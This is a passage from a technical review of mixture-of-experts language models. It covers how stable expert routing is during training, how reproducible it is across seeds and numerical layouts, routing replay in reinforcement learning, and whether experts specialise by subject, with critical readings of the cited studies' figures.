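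This looks worse than the results for OLMoE, but the measure is also stricter. If a token has its final expert at all of the 120 checks except the hundredth, this measure counts it as settled only after 83 per cent of training, whereas saturation would count a mismatch at that one checkpoint and a match at all the others.

StableMoE stops expert assignments from changing by freezing them early in training. For the first 6,000 steps, the router and experts train together as usual, while a small second router learns to predict the first one's choices from the token alone. StableMoE then freezes the second router and uses it to choose the experts for the remaining 54,000 steps. From then on, every occurrence of a token goes to the same expert, regardless of context. The original router's scores still determine how strongly the chosen expert's output counts.

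Freezing the routing improved the models slightly. Dai and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, where lower is better. On validation text, a frozen router reduced BASE Layer's perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41. StableMoE scored 19.28 with freezing and 19.48 without it. Delaying the freeze by extending the first stage to half of training didn't help, and perplexity was 19.41. Giving the second router access to context didn't help either.

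Grouter takes its routing from a model that has already finished training. Xu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter network to imitate the first router of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They froze this network and used it to choose the experts in every layer of new models from the first training step. One such model reached the baseline's validation loss with 23.3 per cent of the data.

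Part of the lower loss may come from leaked information rather than from stable routing. The imitation network consists of transformer encoder blocks, which normally let each token use information from later tokens. If these blocks do, the choice of experts could reveal something about the next token, which the language model is supposed to predict.

### How much the learning rate explains

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and most training schedules reduce it towards the end. As the steps shrink, neighbouring checkpoints become more alike overall, including in their routing. Routing agreement between late checkpoints could therefore rise even if the router has not found a particularly good way to divide the tokens.

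A falling learning rate can't explain why routing settles early. Kang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant from the end of a short warm-up until the last tenth of training, so agreement with the final checkpoint rose to 70 per cent by the midpoint while the rate was at its maximum. The final checkpoint itself does come after the reduction. In Jha and colleagues' runs, the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, which is about half the length of the smallest runs if step 400 is a tenth of the way through. Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints climbed from chance to about 90 per cent while the rate was still rising.

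The late figures are harder to interpret because Jha and colleagues lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak after the warm-up. The resulting smaller weight updates may account for some of the final rise to more than 95 per cent.

StableMoE's results show that a falling learning rate doesn't by itself stop tokens from changing experts. Dai and colleagues list a linear decay schedule. If the rate falls to zero and BASE Layer used the same schedule, the last fifth of training accounts for only about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the learning rate summed over all steps, ignoring the warm-up. Yet 15.4 per cent of BASE Layer's tokens still changed experts in that period. To test whether assignments settle for reasons other than the falling learning rate, researchers could space their checkpoints by equal sums of the learning rate instead of equal numbers of steps.

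### Settled routing need not be meaningful

A router that settles early may only have made an accidental division of the text permanent, and stability alone can't rule this out.

Hash Layer, one of the designs that Dai and colleagues compare with StableMoE, is an extreme example. It assigns tokens to experts with a fixed, random lookup table drawn up before training. Its saturation is therefore 100 per cent from the first step, and there is no reason why the words that share an expert should have anything in common. Dai and colleagues report these perplexities on test text:

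| Design | How it chooses experts | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Learned throughout training | 19.20 | 16.21 |
| BASE Layer | Learned, with an auction to balance the load | 19.69 | 15.75 |
| Hash Layer | Random table, fixed from the start | 19.25 | 15.79 |
| StableMoE | Learned, then frozen | 18.93 | 15.59 |

Hash Layer's random table almost matched the Switch Transformer in the smaller model and beat it in the larger one. StableMoE did better than Hash Layer at both sizes, so learning the assignment has a small advantage. Evidently experts can adapt to an arbitrary set of words and still produce a good language model. A stable assignment and a low perplexity therefore don't show that a person could make sense of the routing.

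Learned routing had a bigger advantage in a more recent experiment. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) trained models with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, 4 of which run for each token. Perplexity was 16.14 with fixed random router matrices, compared with 12.91 with learned routers. Average accuracy on eight tests was 45.1 per cent with the fixed routers and 47.5 per cent with the learned ones.

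These random routers are not perfectly stable, however. The router matrix stays fixed, but the hidden states it scores keep changing as the rest of the network learns, so a token can still move to another expert. Gu and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Uneven load may also explain part of the difference in perplexity, because the researchers kept the balancing penalty for this model but a frozen router can't adjust its own weights in response.

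Jha and colleagues tested more directly whether settled routing goes along with specialised experts. They switched off one expert at a time in the finished model and measured how much the loss increased. A large increase means the other experts can't easily make up for the missing one. They mainly studied what happens when training repeats the same data. Going from one pass over the data to 32 multiplied the median increase in loss from removing an expert by 2.3 in a model with 128 experts, but only by 1.1 in a model with 16. Dropout, which here randomly zeroes individual values inside the network, made this increase smaller at every level of repetition. The routing had hardened early in all of these settings, so early hardening is weak evidence of how replaceable the experts are.

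Dropout's effect on stability is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. The researchers write in the main text that models with dropout showed less ossification at 64 repetitions, in the conclusion that dropout doesn't affect it, and in a figure caption that dropout increases stability.

Very stable routing can also accompany poor performance. Routing agreement between late checkpoints rose as the training data was repeated, up to about 32 passes. At that point, the 64-expert model's loss on held-out web text had risen from 4.53 with no repetition to 6.04. The loss of a dense model of the same active size rose only from 4.86 to 5.27.

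Jha and colleagues suggest that fixed routing contributes to this overfitting by repeatedly giving each expert the same small part of the data. The smallest models train on 50 million unique tokens when the data is repeated 32 times. With 4 of 64 experts running per token, an average expert sees only about 3 million unique tokens. But dropout greatly reduced the overfitting, and by their account it did not work through the router. They conclude that the main problem is probably what the experts learn, not how the router assigns tokens.

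Once assignments settle, the experts come to depend on receiving their usual tokens. When Xu and colleagues randomised the router's choices after 1,000 training steps, the model still performed well, but doing so later sharply increased the loss. Randomising the assignments in Hash Layer would probably also increase the loss, since its experts adapt to a fixed set of words too.

### What happens after pretraining

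Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, first on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and then on preferences or rewards. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with OLMoE and switched off the balancing penalty. The load stayed spread across the experts, although without the penalty a few of them could have ended up handling most of the tokens. Measured on the instruction data, the penalty's value barely changed during instruction tuning, from 12.22 to 12.16. On code it rose from 13.85 to 14.85, so the load became somewhat less even. Overall expert use also looked much the same after instruction tuning and preference tuning.

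The researchers think this is probably because the assignments were fixed early in pretraining. But their evidence shows only how busy the experts were, not which tokens they processed. Two equally busy experts could exchange half their tokens without changing the penalty or the usage counts. OLMoE's weights are public, so anyone could settle the question by applying the saturation formula to the models before and after tuning.

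Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, may be more sensitive to changes in routing. Xu and colleagues, citing two papers from 2025, write that volatile expert activation can prevent it from converging properly. They suggest a frozen router as a remedy but have not yet tested it in reinforcement learning.

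## How much of the routing returns when a model is trained again

Routing that settles early in one training run may settle differently in the next. In *MoE Pretraining*, Esther Xin tested this by training 80 small language models and comparing them with reference runs that differed in only one detail.

### Eighty runs and a change in the last digit

The standard model has six layers, each with 16 experts, and runs 4 experts per layer for each token. It has 25 million parameters, uses 10 million of them per token, and trains on 20 million tokens of educational web text in 1,221 steps. Some runs change the seed or the order of the data. Others keep both and change only the layout, meaning how the work is split among processors.

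The layout affects the results only through rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit, and each layout adds the same numbers in a different order. Repeating a run with the same layout gave identical results, so random scheduling can't explain the differences. Xin also tried the smallest possible change to a single starting weight.

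To see how far apart two models had ended up, Xin gave both the same 16,384 tokens of new text and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions of each next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities the two models give to token v. Identical predictions score 0. A score of 0.28 means the second model typically gives the first model's likely tokens about three-quarters of the probability the first model gives them. For routing, Xin measured the share of decisions (one per token and layer) in which the two models chose different sets of experts.

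| What changed | Final KL divergence | Relative to a new seed | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | 0.512 | 1.46 | 96% |
| Seed | 0.350 | 1.00 | not comparable |
| Layout | 0.280 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Last digit of one weight | 0.283 | 0.81 | 93% |
| Number of processor threads | 0.277 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Layout, in a dense model | 0.043 | 0.12 | no routing |

The layout did not affect quality. The final loss was between 4.576 and 4.610 for the reference and the eight other layouts, and between 4.582 and 4.626 for four new seeds. But changing the layout changed the predictions 80 per cent as much as a new seed did, and 92 per cent of routing decisions differed.

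The size of the initial disturbance hardly mattered either. In some runs, each machine balanced the load or limited the tokens per expert using only its own share of the batch, which changes the training rule. After eight steps, these runs had diverged about 400 times further than runs where only the layout changed, but by the end both groups had diverged equally far.

The dense model in the table has the same active size as the mixture-of-experts model and used 32-bit arithmetic. With coarser 16-bit arithmetic, changing the layout moved the dense model 0.58 times as far as changing the seed did, compared with 0.81 for the mixture-of-experts model. Developers usually train large models at low precision, so the gap between the two designs may be smaller in practice than the figure of 0.12 suggests.

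### How a rounding error spreads

Top-k routing amplifies a tiny difference when two experts are almost tied for the last place in the chosen set. Xin measures how close a decision was by its margin:

$$m = \frac{g_{(k)} - g_{(k+1)}}{\sigma}$$

The numerator is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score, and σ is the spread of that token's scores. Xin calls a decision a near-tie if its margin is below 0.01.

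Suppose experts 4 and 9 are nearly tied for the last place among a token's selected experts, and rounding puts expert 4 ahead in one training run and expert 9 ahead in the other. Only the selected expert gets a gradient (the signal used to adjust its weights) from that token, so after the next update both experts differ between the two runs, usually by much more than a rounding error. Their slightly different outputs change the scores in later layers and at later steps, so the runs select different experts in more near-ties.

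The early flips fit this account. After 16 steps, a new layout had changed at most 0.1 per cent of routing decisions, and the tenth of decisions with the smallest margins had flipped 65 to 130 times as often as the rest. Xin also computed the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped decision had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A value of 0.5 would mean no relation between margin and flipping. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 at step 8, but about 0.6 from step 128 onwards, because the weights had moved so far apart that decisions with large margins flipped too.

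An AUC near 1 is expected, since a tiny disturbance can only flip decisions with tiny margins. The dense model is better evidence that the router causes the divergence, because it has no router and barely diverged in 32-bit arithmetic. A direct test would force a disturbed run to use the reference run's expert choices and check whether the two still diverge, but none of the 80 runs does this.

### What an exact match requires

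The 92 per cent figure is the share of routing decisions in which at least one chosen expert changed, not the share of experts that changed. The stability test of Xu and colleagues counts changes the same way. If each chosen expert independently had a 53 per cent chance of appearing in the other run's set, all four would match 8 per cent of the time, which is the observed rate. By comparison, two unrelated routers with an even load would share 25 per cent of their choices.

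This matters most when Xin compares models with different numbers of experts. These models always run a quarter of their experts, and the experts get smaller as their number grows, so the total and active sizes stay the same. The last column of this table shows the disagreement we would expect if every chosen expert had a 50 per cent chance of recurring, whatever the number of experts:

| Experts run per token | Possible sets | Near-ties | Decisions that differ | Expected if half the experts recur |
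|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 28 | 2.7% | 68% | 75% |
| 4 of 16 | 1,820 | 6.6% | 94% | 94% |
| 8 of 32 | 10.5 million | 11.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 16 of 64 | about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 23.3% | 100% | 99.998% |

Xin concludes that finer experts make routing less reproducible. But the rise in disagreement from 68 to 100 per cent may come mostly from the test becoming stricter as more experts have to match, since a constant overlap of one half would produce nearly the same rise. With 64 experts, two runs could agree on 15 of the 16 experts chosen for every token and still score 100 per cent disagreement. Measuring overlap with the formula used for router saturation would settle this, and the results would be directly comparable because chance overlap is 25 per cent in all four models.

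Near-ties became 8.6 times as common because eight times as many scores fell within a similar range, making the gaps between neighbouring scores about eight times smaller. But each flip matters less, because it replaces one expert in 16 instead of one in two.

This may help explain why the predictions drifted about equally far in all four models, by 0.80 to 0.85 of the seed level. Xin suggests that small experts are largely interchangeable, so a token gets a similar result from a different expert. It is also possible that most of each token's experts stayed the same.

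Xin matches experts across runs by their index. That is reasonable when the runs start from the same weights, but two experts could still swap roles in the first few hundred steps, and the swap would count as disagreement.

### Disturbances later in training

Xin resumed the reference run from saved checkpoints with a new layout to find out when training is most sensitive. When the layout changed after 10 per cent of training, 58 to 61 per cent of routing decisions were different at the end, and the gap in predictions was about 35 per cent of the gap produced by a new seed. When it changed after 84 per cent, only 15 per cent of decisions differed, and the gap in predictions was 2 per cent of that produced by a new seed. Changing the last digit of a weight at the same points had the same effect as changing the layout.

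The late switch left only 197 steps for the runs to diverge, but this doesn't fully explain the small effect. Runs that differed from the start had a KL divergence of about 0.07 after 128 steps, ten times the 0.007 from the late switch. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in neural networks generally, where tiny disturbances push runs apart during an initial "chaotic" phase, but sensitivity to them then drops rapidly.

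The 15 per cent disagreement after the late switch would correspond to an overlap of about 96 per cent by the exact-match calculation above. The overlap after the switch at 10 per cent of training would be about 80 per cent. An assignment therefore seems fairly robust once it has begun to settle, but small chance differences at the start can determine which assignment the router learns.

These models are small and their training was very short. Xin's largest has 117 million parameters, and OLMoE trained on about 255,000 times as much text. At the three sizes that Xin tested, a new layout moved the predictions by 0.81, 0.88 and 0.86 of the seed level. The effect shows no sign of disappearing as models grow, but the range of sizes is narrow. The learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up, so the runs can't show what happens when it falls.

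### Matching experts from different seeds

Xin gives no routing figure for different seeds, since that would require relabelling the experts. Researchers often relabel them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching from a table of pairwise scores.

For example, suppose two runs, A and B, have two experts each. Expert A1 shares 50 tokens with B1 and 40 with B2, while A2 shares 45 with B1 and 10 with B2. Pairing the most similar experts first would match A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 60 shared tokens. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 40 + 45 = 85. The algorithm finds the best total without trying every matching, and the number of steps it needs grows with the cube of the number of experts. For 64 experts, that is on the order of 262,000 steps, compared with about 10<sup>89</sup> possible matchings.

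In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether specialisation in an image model returns with a new seed. They trained a network to imitate three existing vision models, called teachers: CLIP (strong on meaning), DINOv2 (fine detail) and SAM (shapes and boundaries). Four of the network's layers have 15 experts each, and each of these layers runs 3 experts per image patch. The researchers recorded how often each expert ran for each teacher, then matched the experts of every other seed to those of the first. They report that the same pattern of preferences between teachers and experts "consistently re-emerges".

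The evidence for this is a set of heatmaps, with no agreement score or comparison with random routing. The router also receives the identity of the teacher it should imitate, much as the small recurrent networks of Cook and colleagues received task labels. If the router gives each teacher its own group of experts in every run, the matching will align these groups whichever experts they contain. The heatmaps therefore support the claim that the network separates the teachers each time, but they don't show that an individual image patch would go to corresponding experts across runs. The descriptions of the layers also conflict. In the seed test, the early layers show sharp preferences and the deepest one shows more mixing, while another appendix describes the earliest of these layers as diffuse and the later ones as sharply specialised.

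Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared language models trained from two random seeds, with 1,024 very small experts in each of eight layers. For each expert, they listed the 20 vocabulary items its output favours most and found the most similar list in the other run. They scored similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The best matches averaged 0.15 in one design and 0.13 in another, which means about 5 of the 20 items were shared.

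Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this as about 500 times the random level of 0.0003, but they are comparing the best of 1,024 pairs of lists with the average for one random pair. With a vocabulary of 32,000 items, a random list would almost always share at least one item with one of 1,024 others, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 1/39, or about 0.026. If every item is equally likely, the real overlap is about five times chance. That still suggests that some functions return with a new seed, but much less strongly than a factor of 500 would.

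The experts' weights showed no such resemblance. The best match had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 0.107. Searching for the best match gives about 0.116 by chance, which Ternovtsii and Bilak did account for here. The experts could still work in the same way, because two networks with different seeds can store the same information in different directions of the hidden state. Two experts that do the same job may therefore have unrelated weights.

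### Averaging two trained models

A related line of work tests whether two trained models can be averaged. If θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the complete sets of weights and L is the loss, the loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between them:

$$B = \max_{0 \le t \le 1} \Big[ L\big(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B\big) - \big(t L(\theta_A) + (1-t) L(\theta_B)\big) \Big]$$

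Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. They then lie in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss stays low.

Xin found a loss barrier of 3.54 between models trained from different seeds when the experts were not relabelled. Both models had a loss of about 4.6, so the worst mixture of the two had a loss of about 8.1. Guessing uniformly among all 16,384 vocabulary tokens would give a loss of 9.7. The barrier was 0.42 when only the layout differed, and zero for runs that resumed from a checkpoint with a new layout.

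Tran, Bui and colleagues report much lower barriers in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*. They first match the experts with the Hungarian algorithm, comparing either the router's weights for each expert or the weights inside the experts. Then they match the neurons within each matched pair. After this matching, they found low-loss paths between models in image and language tasks, with 2 to 16 experts per layer and several kinds of routing.

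With four experts there are only 24 possible orders, so Tran and colleagues could check their matching against all of them. On average, the order it chose ranked between second and fifth, but it closed at least 96 per cent of the gap in barrier between no matching and the best order. Several orders evidently work almost equally well, so we can't use a low barrier to identify which expert in one run corresponds to which in the other.

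These results are compatible with Xin's barrier of about 3.5. They differ partly because Xin didn't match anything, but probably more because Tran and colleagues varied only the experts and routers between models. They took one transformer, replaced the feed-forward network in one or more layers with randomly initialised experts, and trained only the new parts with different seeds. The attention layers stayed the same, so both models represented information in largely the same directions. In Xin's runs, a new seed changed the entire network.

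Xin's dense models support this explanation. They have no experts to mismatch, yet the barrier between models trained from two seeds was 3.55, almost exactly the same as for the mixture-of-experts models. Relabelling the experts alone would therefore probably leave most of the barrier. Removing the barrier would also require matching the attention heads and the directions of the hidden state.

The barrier concerns the loss of averages of two models, so two models can have a barrier of zero and still route text differently. Xin's runs that resumed at 10 per cent of training had no barrier, even though about 60 per cent of their routing decisions differed. To measure how much of the routing returns with a new seed, researchers would have to match the experts on one set of texts and count the overlap on another, because counting it on the same texts would inflate the result.

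### When the same model reads the same text twice

Rounding can change the routing even without a new training run. This is a problem in reinforcement learning, where developers usually generate the model's answers with one program and compute the weight updates with another. The two programs use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how much the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B differs between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model. The model has 48 layers and runs 8 of 128 experts in each. They had it answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the generation program, then passed the same text through the training program. About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed. A different expert was chosen in at least one layer for 94 per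 cent of tokens, and in about six layers per token on average.

How large this difference looks again depends on the unit counted. If each mismatch replaced only one of the eight experts, almost 99 per cent of the individual choices would agree. Some tokens must also have many mismatches and others none, because if every decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have at least one change.

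The mismatch also affects the predictions. The KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. Both values are far smaller than the 0.28 between Xin's separately trained models, but reinforcement learning treats the generated answers as if the model being updated had produced them. When the probabilities differ, that assumption fails and training can collapse.

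The remedy of Ma and colleagues, called rollout routing replay, records the set of experts chosen for each token during generation. The training program then uses this recorded set S<sub>gen</sub> but computes the routing weights from its own scores g:

$$w_e = \frac{\exp(g_e)}{\sum_{j \in S_{\text{gen}}} \exp(g_j)} \quad \text{for } e \in S_{\text{gen}}$$

The router can therefore still learn how much weight to give each of these experts. Replay reduced the KL divergence to 0.00075, removing almost nine-tenths of the excess over the dense model. In one experiment, training without replay collapsed after 60 steps and reached a best average score of 62.2 on four mathematics tests, while training with replay ran for all 180 steps and reached 71.8. Replay added 3.45 per cent to the time per token.

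Other teams report mixed benefits from replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. *Relax* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B in which replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38 per cent, but rewards followed the same course with and without it.

Replay has a drawback when the model has changed since it generated the answer. This happens when training makes several updates from one batch of answers, or when generation and training run at the same time. The current router may then select different experts for reasons other than rounding. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that replay gives no gradient to experts that the current router would select but the old one didn't, and can give gradient to experts that the current router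 has dropped.

They instead discard the 8 per cent of answers whose expert use has changed most and let the current router choose experts freely for the rest. With generation and training running at the same time, the average best score on two mathematics competitions was 65.4, compared with 60.9 with replay. The comparison isn't quite even, because their method also corrects for differences in token probabilities and the replay runs did not. With that correction alone, the score was 59.9, so discarding answers added 5.5 points.

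Jin and colleagues measure the change in routing by comparing how often each expert was used across a whole answer. If two tokens swapped experts, the totals would stay the same and the score would be zero, even though both routes had changed. Their score can therefore understate changes in routing, while the exact-set measure Xin uses can make small changes look large.

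## Whether different subjects, meanings and languages use different experts

A record of which experts a model used can reveal the subject it was dealing with only if different subjects use different experts. Recent findings differ on how often this happens, and much of the difference comes from which tokens were counted.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that different subjects share most of their experts. They examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model that runs 6 of 64 routed experts per layer plus two shared ones. The inputs came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

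For each question, they record every layer's routing weights, by default at the last token of the prompt. They then average each expert's weight over all questions in a domain.

Next, they check whether each domain has recognisable routing, using a silhouette score. For each question, let a be the average distance between its routing weights and those of other questions in its domain, and b the average distance to the questions of the nearest other domain. The score is

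$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.2. A score near 1 means the domain forms a tight, separate cluster, and a negative score means the question is closer to another domain. Only domains with a high enough average score go on to the last step.

The researchers rank the experts within each domain by average weight and keep those in the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains, or at least eight of the nine. For each expert they keep, they compute the mean and variance of its rank across domains. An expert joins the "standing committee" unless another candidate is at least as low on both measures and lower on one. If one expert has an average rank of 2 with a variance of 1, and another has an average rank of 3 with a variance of 0.5, both join. An expert with an average rank of 4 and a variance of 2 doesn't.

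To compare two domains directly, Wang and colleagues compute the Jaccard similarity of their top-k sets. This is the index that Ternovtsii and Bilak used for vocabulary lists, applied here to experts. Two sets of eight that share seven experts have nine distinct members, so their similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. They also compute a Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the routing weight is spread over the experts:

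| Model | Average Jaccard | Lowest Jaccard | Average Gini | Gini if k experts shared all weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.874 | 0.796 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.867 | 0.530 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

In OLMoE and Qwen3, an average of 0.87 means that two domains share about 7.5 of their top 8 experts. The lowest value, 0.53, means that they share about 5.5. Two random sets of 8 from 64 experts would share one expert on average. The committees have one to five members and receive 14 to 71 per cent of a layer's routing weight.

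Wang and colleagues also found that tokens such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and question marks activate the committee. They concluded that the committee handles reasoning structure and syntax while the outer experts supply specialised knowledge. However, they counted a link between a token and an expert only if it appeared in at least three domains. Few chemical symbols or financial terms occur in three domains, so this rule favours common words.

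### How much of the concentration is arithmetic

The Gini coefficient here is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |c_i - c_j|}{2E \sum_{i} c_i}$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the average weight of expert i over all domains. It is 0 if all E experts have the same weight and close to 1 if one expert has almost everything. If k experts share the weight equally and the rest get none, G = 1 − k/E, which is the last column of the table. The measured values are only 0.01 to 0.02 higher. Once we know that the domains have nearly the same top experts, the Gini coefficient therefore adds very little.

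Wang and colleagues note that Qwen3 has the highest value and suggest that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger. But running 8 of 128 experts instead of 8 of 64 alone raises the even-split value from 0.875 to 0.938.

The committee's share of the weight has a similar explanation. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four receives 66.3 per cent of the weight. If the six selected experts split the weight evenly, any four of them would receive 66.7 per cent. The paper reports that the average member of this committee gets 29.5 times as much weight as the average non-member. An even split would give a ratio of 30, because 58 of the 60 non-members would get nothing.

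In the paper's layer-by-layer results, the committee has more than half of the routing mass in only 15 of 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's, although the abstract says it "consistently captures the majority of routing mass".

The selection rule also limits the committee's size. With k = 8, the top-eight lists of nine domains have 72 places in total. Each candidate fills at least eight of them, so there can be at most nine candidates, whether the layer has 64 experts or 128. If one expert ranks first in every domain, it excludes all the others, leaving a committee of one, as in OLMoE's first layer. We therefore can't conclude much from committees staying small when the number of experts doubles.

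The nine domains favour nearly the same experts at the last token, so the high Jaccard similarity is not a product of this arithmetic. The shared preference may only mean that the hidden states at that token are alike, because a router sends similar hidden states to similar experts.

### What happens at the last token

Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, such as "Answer:". If these prompts do too, the last token and the words just before it are the same for every question, and the overlap may mostly reflect how the models route a colon before an answer. Attention can still carry information about the subject into that token.

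The load on OLMoE's experts suggests that the last token is unusual. On general web text this load is nearly even, and if it were perfectly even, any three experts would handle 4.7 per cent of the traffic. OLMoE's committees of three receive 44 per cent of the weight, so they can't receive this large a share on all tokens.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, average routing weights over the whole text instead of using only the last token. They point out that routing weights vary more from token to token than hidden states do, depending on things like part of speech and position, so the average is more stable and representative.

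Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on web text, using only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, to test whether their result depends on the multiple-choice format. They used 1,000 texts in ten languages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and sorted them into four groups: European, Asian, Middle Eastern (only Arabic), and English with Russian. They report results for 14 of the model's 26 mixture-of-experts layers. Committees of one to four experts appeared again, with 12 to 66 per cent of the weight, and the researchers conclude that these committees aren't an artefact of MMLU.

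But the members are mostly different. Across the 14 layers, only 8 of the 28 committee members on web text also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer, with no more than one shared in any layer. That is more than the one we would expect by chance, so a few experts do rank highly on both kinds of text. Still, most of the committee changes with the input, which is hard to reconcile with calling it domain-invariant. The test also compares languages, so it can't show whether different subjects would share experts in ordinary prose.

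The committee's membership also depends on how many experts the model runs. When Wang and colleagues reduced this number in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39 per cent of the original members remained. With 4 experts, 17 per cent remained, and with 12 or 16, less than 30 per cent did.

In another test, they blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent with layer 2's committee blocked, 9 per cent with layer 10's, which is a single expert, and 3 per cent with layer 26's. The model evidently needs these experts, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with blocking random experts or equally busy ones.

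With the layer 26 committee blocked, the model still answered 62 per cent of the questions, but only about 5 per cent of those answers were correct. A model that had lost its knowledge of the subjects should still guess right about a quarter of the time when there are four options. Perhaps the blocked experts helped the model produce an answer in the expected form, which would fit a committee that mainly handles the end of a multiple-choice prompt.

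### Subjects, counted over whole texts

Studies that count all tokens find much larger differences between kinds of text, even in the same models. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) gave OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and had it generate 32 tokens per prompt. Avinash then counted how often each of the 64 experts in each of the 16 layers ran, which gave 1,024 counts per prompt.

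The average cosine similarity between two prompts' expert counts was 0.84 if the prompts came from the same category and 0.62 if they didn't. Simulated random routing with an even load gave a similarity between these two values. A simple classifier given only the expert counts identified the category of 92.5 per cent of prompts held out from training. Categories differed most in the deeper layers.

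Eighty prompts is a small sample, and Avinash didn't control for vocabulary. Code contains brackets and stories contain names, so a router that responded only to individual tokens could also produce this result.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the individual neurons inside the experts of six models, including OLMoE (1,024 neurons per expert) and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking the routing weight into account. Their texts came in nine groups of 128 documents, covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. Each category except code appeared both as multiple-choice questions and as texts of the kind a model might generate.

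Zhou and colleagues then selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different groups and about 6 per cent by chance. The gap largely persisted when they compared only tokens that occur in every group, so differences in vocabulary don't explain most of it.

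Routing also differed by group. Zhou and colleagues picked out the experts with unusually many neurons that were important for one group only, then measured how much traffic those experts received on new documents. In Qwen3, these experts made up 16 per cent of the pool on average, and their share of the traffic was 26 percentage points higher on their own group's text than on other groups' text. The difference was 13.5 points in OLMoE and 3.7 in Qwen1.5-MoE, the weakest case. The neuron scores include the routing weight, so some of the agreement between neurons and routing is built in. After the researchers corrected for how often each expert ran, the typical correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model.

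These groups differ in more than subject, however. One of them, Chinese, is a language, and text format also has a strong effect. Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and generated-style texts shared only 35 per cent of their important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 per cent. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about subjects in general from MMLU questions, which all have the same format.

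Some overlap between subjects is unavoidable, because many tokens don't belong to any subject. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), a classifier correctly identified a token's language only 79 per cent of the time, even though the languages used different scripts. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all the languages. Subjects within a single language share far more tokens.

Lasy and colleagues measured how experts respond to different parts of the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources, and found that some respond especially strongly to particular sources. They caution that these examples are only illustrative. A few such experts don't prove that a whole layer divides its work by subject. If a layer divided its work by source, most experts would receive almost none of a given source's tokens, and a few would receive many times the average.

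### The same word with different meanings

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of meaning on routing from the effect of vocabulary. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, two each from DeepSeek, Mistral (the Mixtral models) and Meta's Llama 4 family. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, has 256 routed experts per layer and runs 8 of them.

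Their first experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in some pairs but not in others, such as "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The second changed only one word in a sentence. For example, a "glorious" show became a "splendid" one, which means nearly the same, or a "notable" one, which doesn't. In both, the prompt contained a request to define the word in context and the beginning of a reply, up to and including that word.

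To compare models with different numbers of experts, Olson and colleagues corrected the overlap for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

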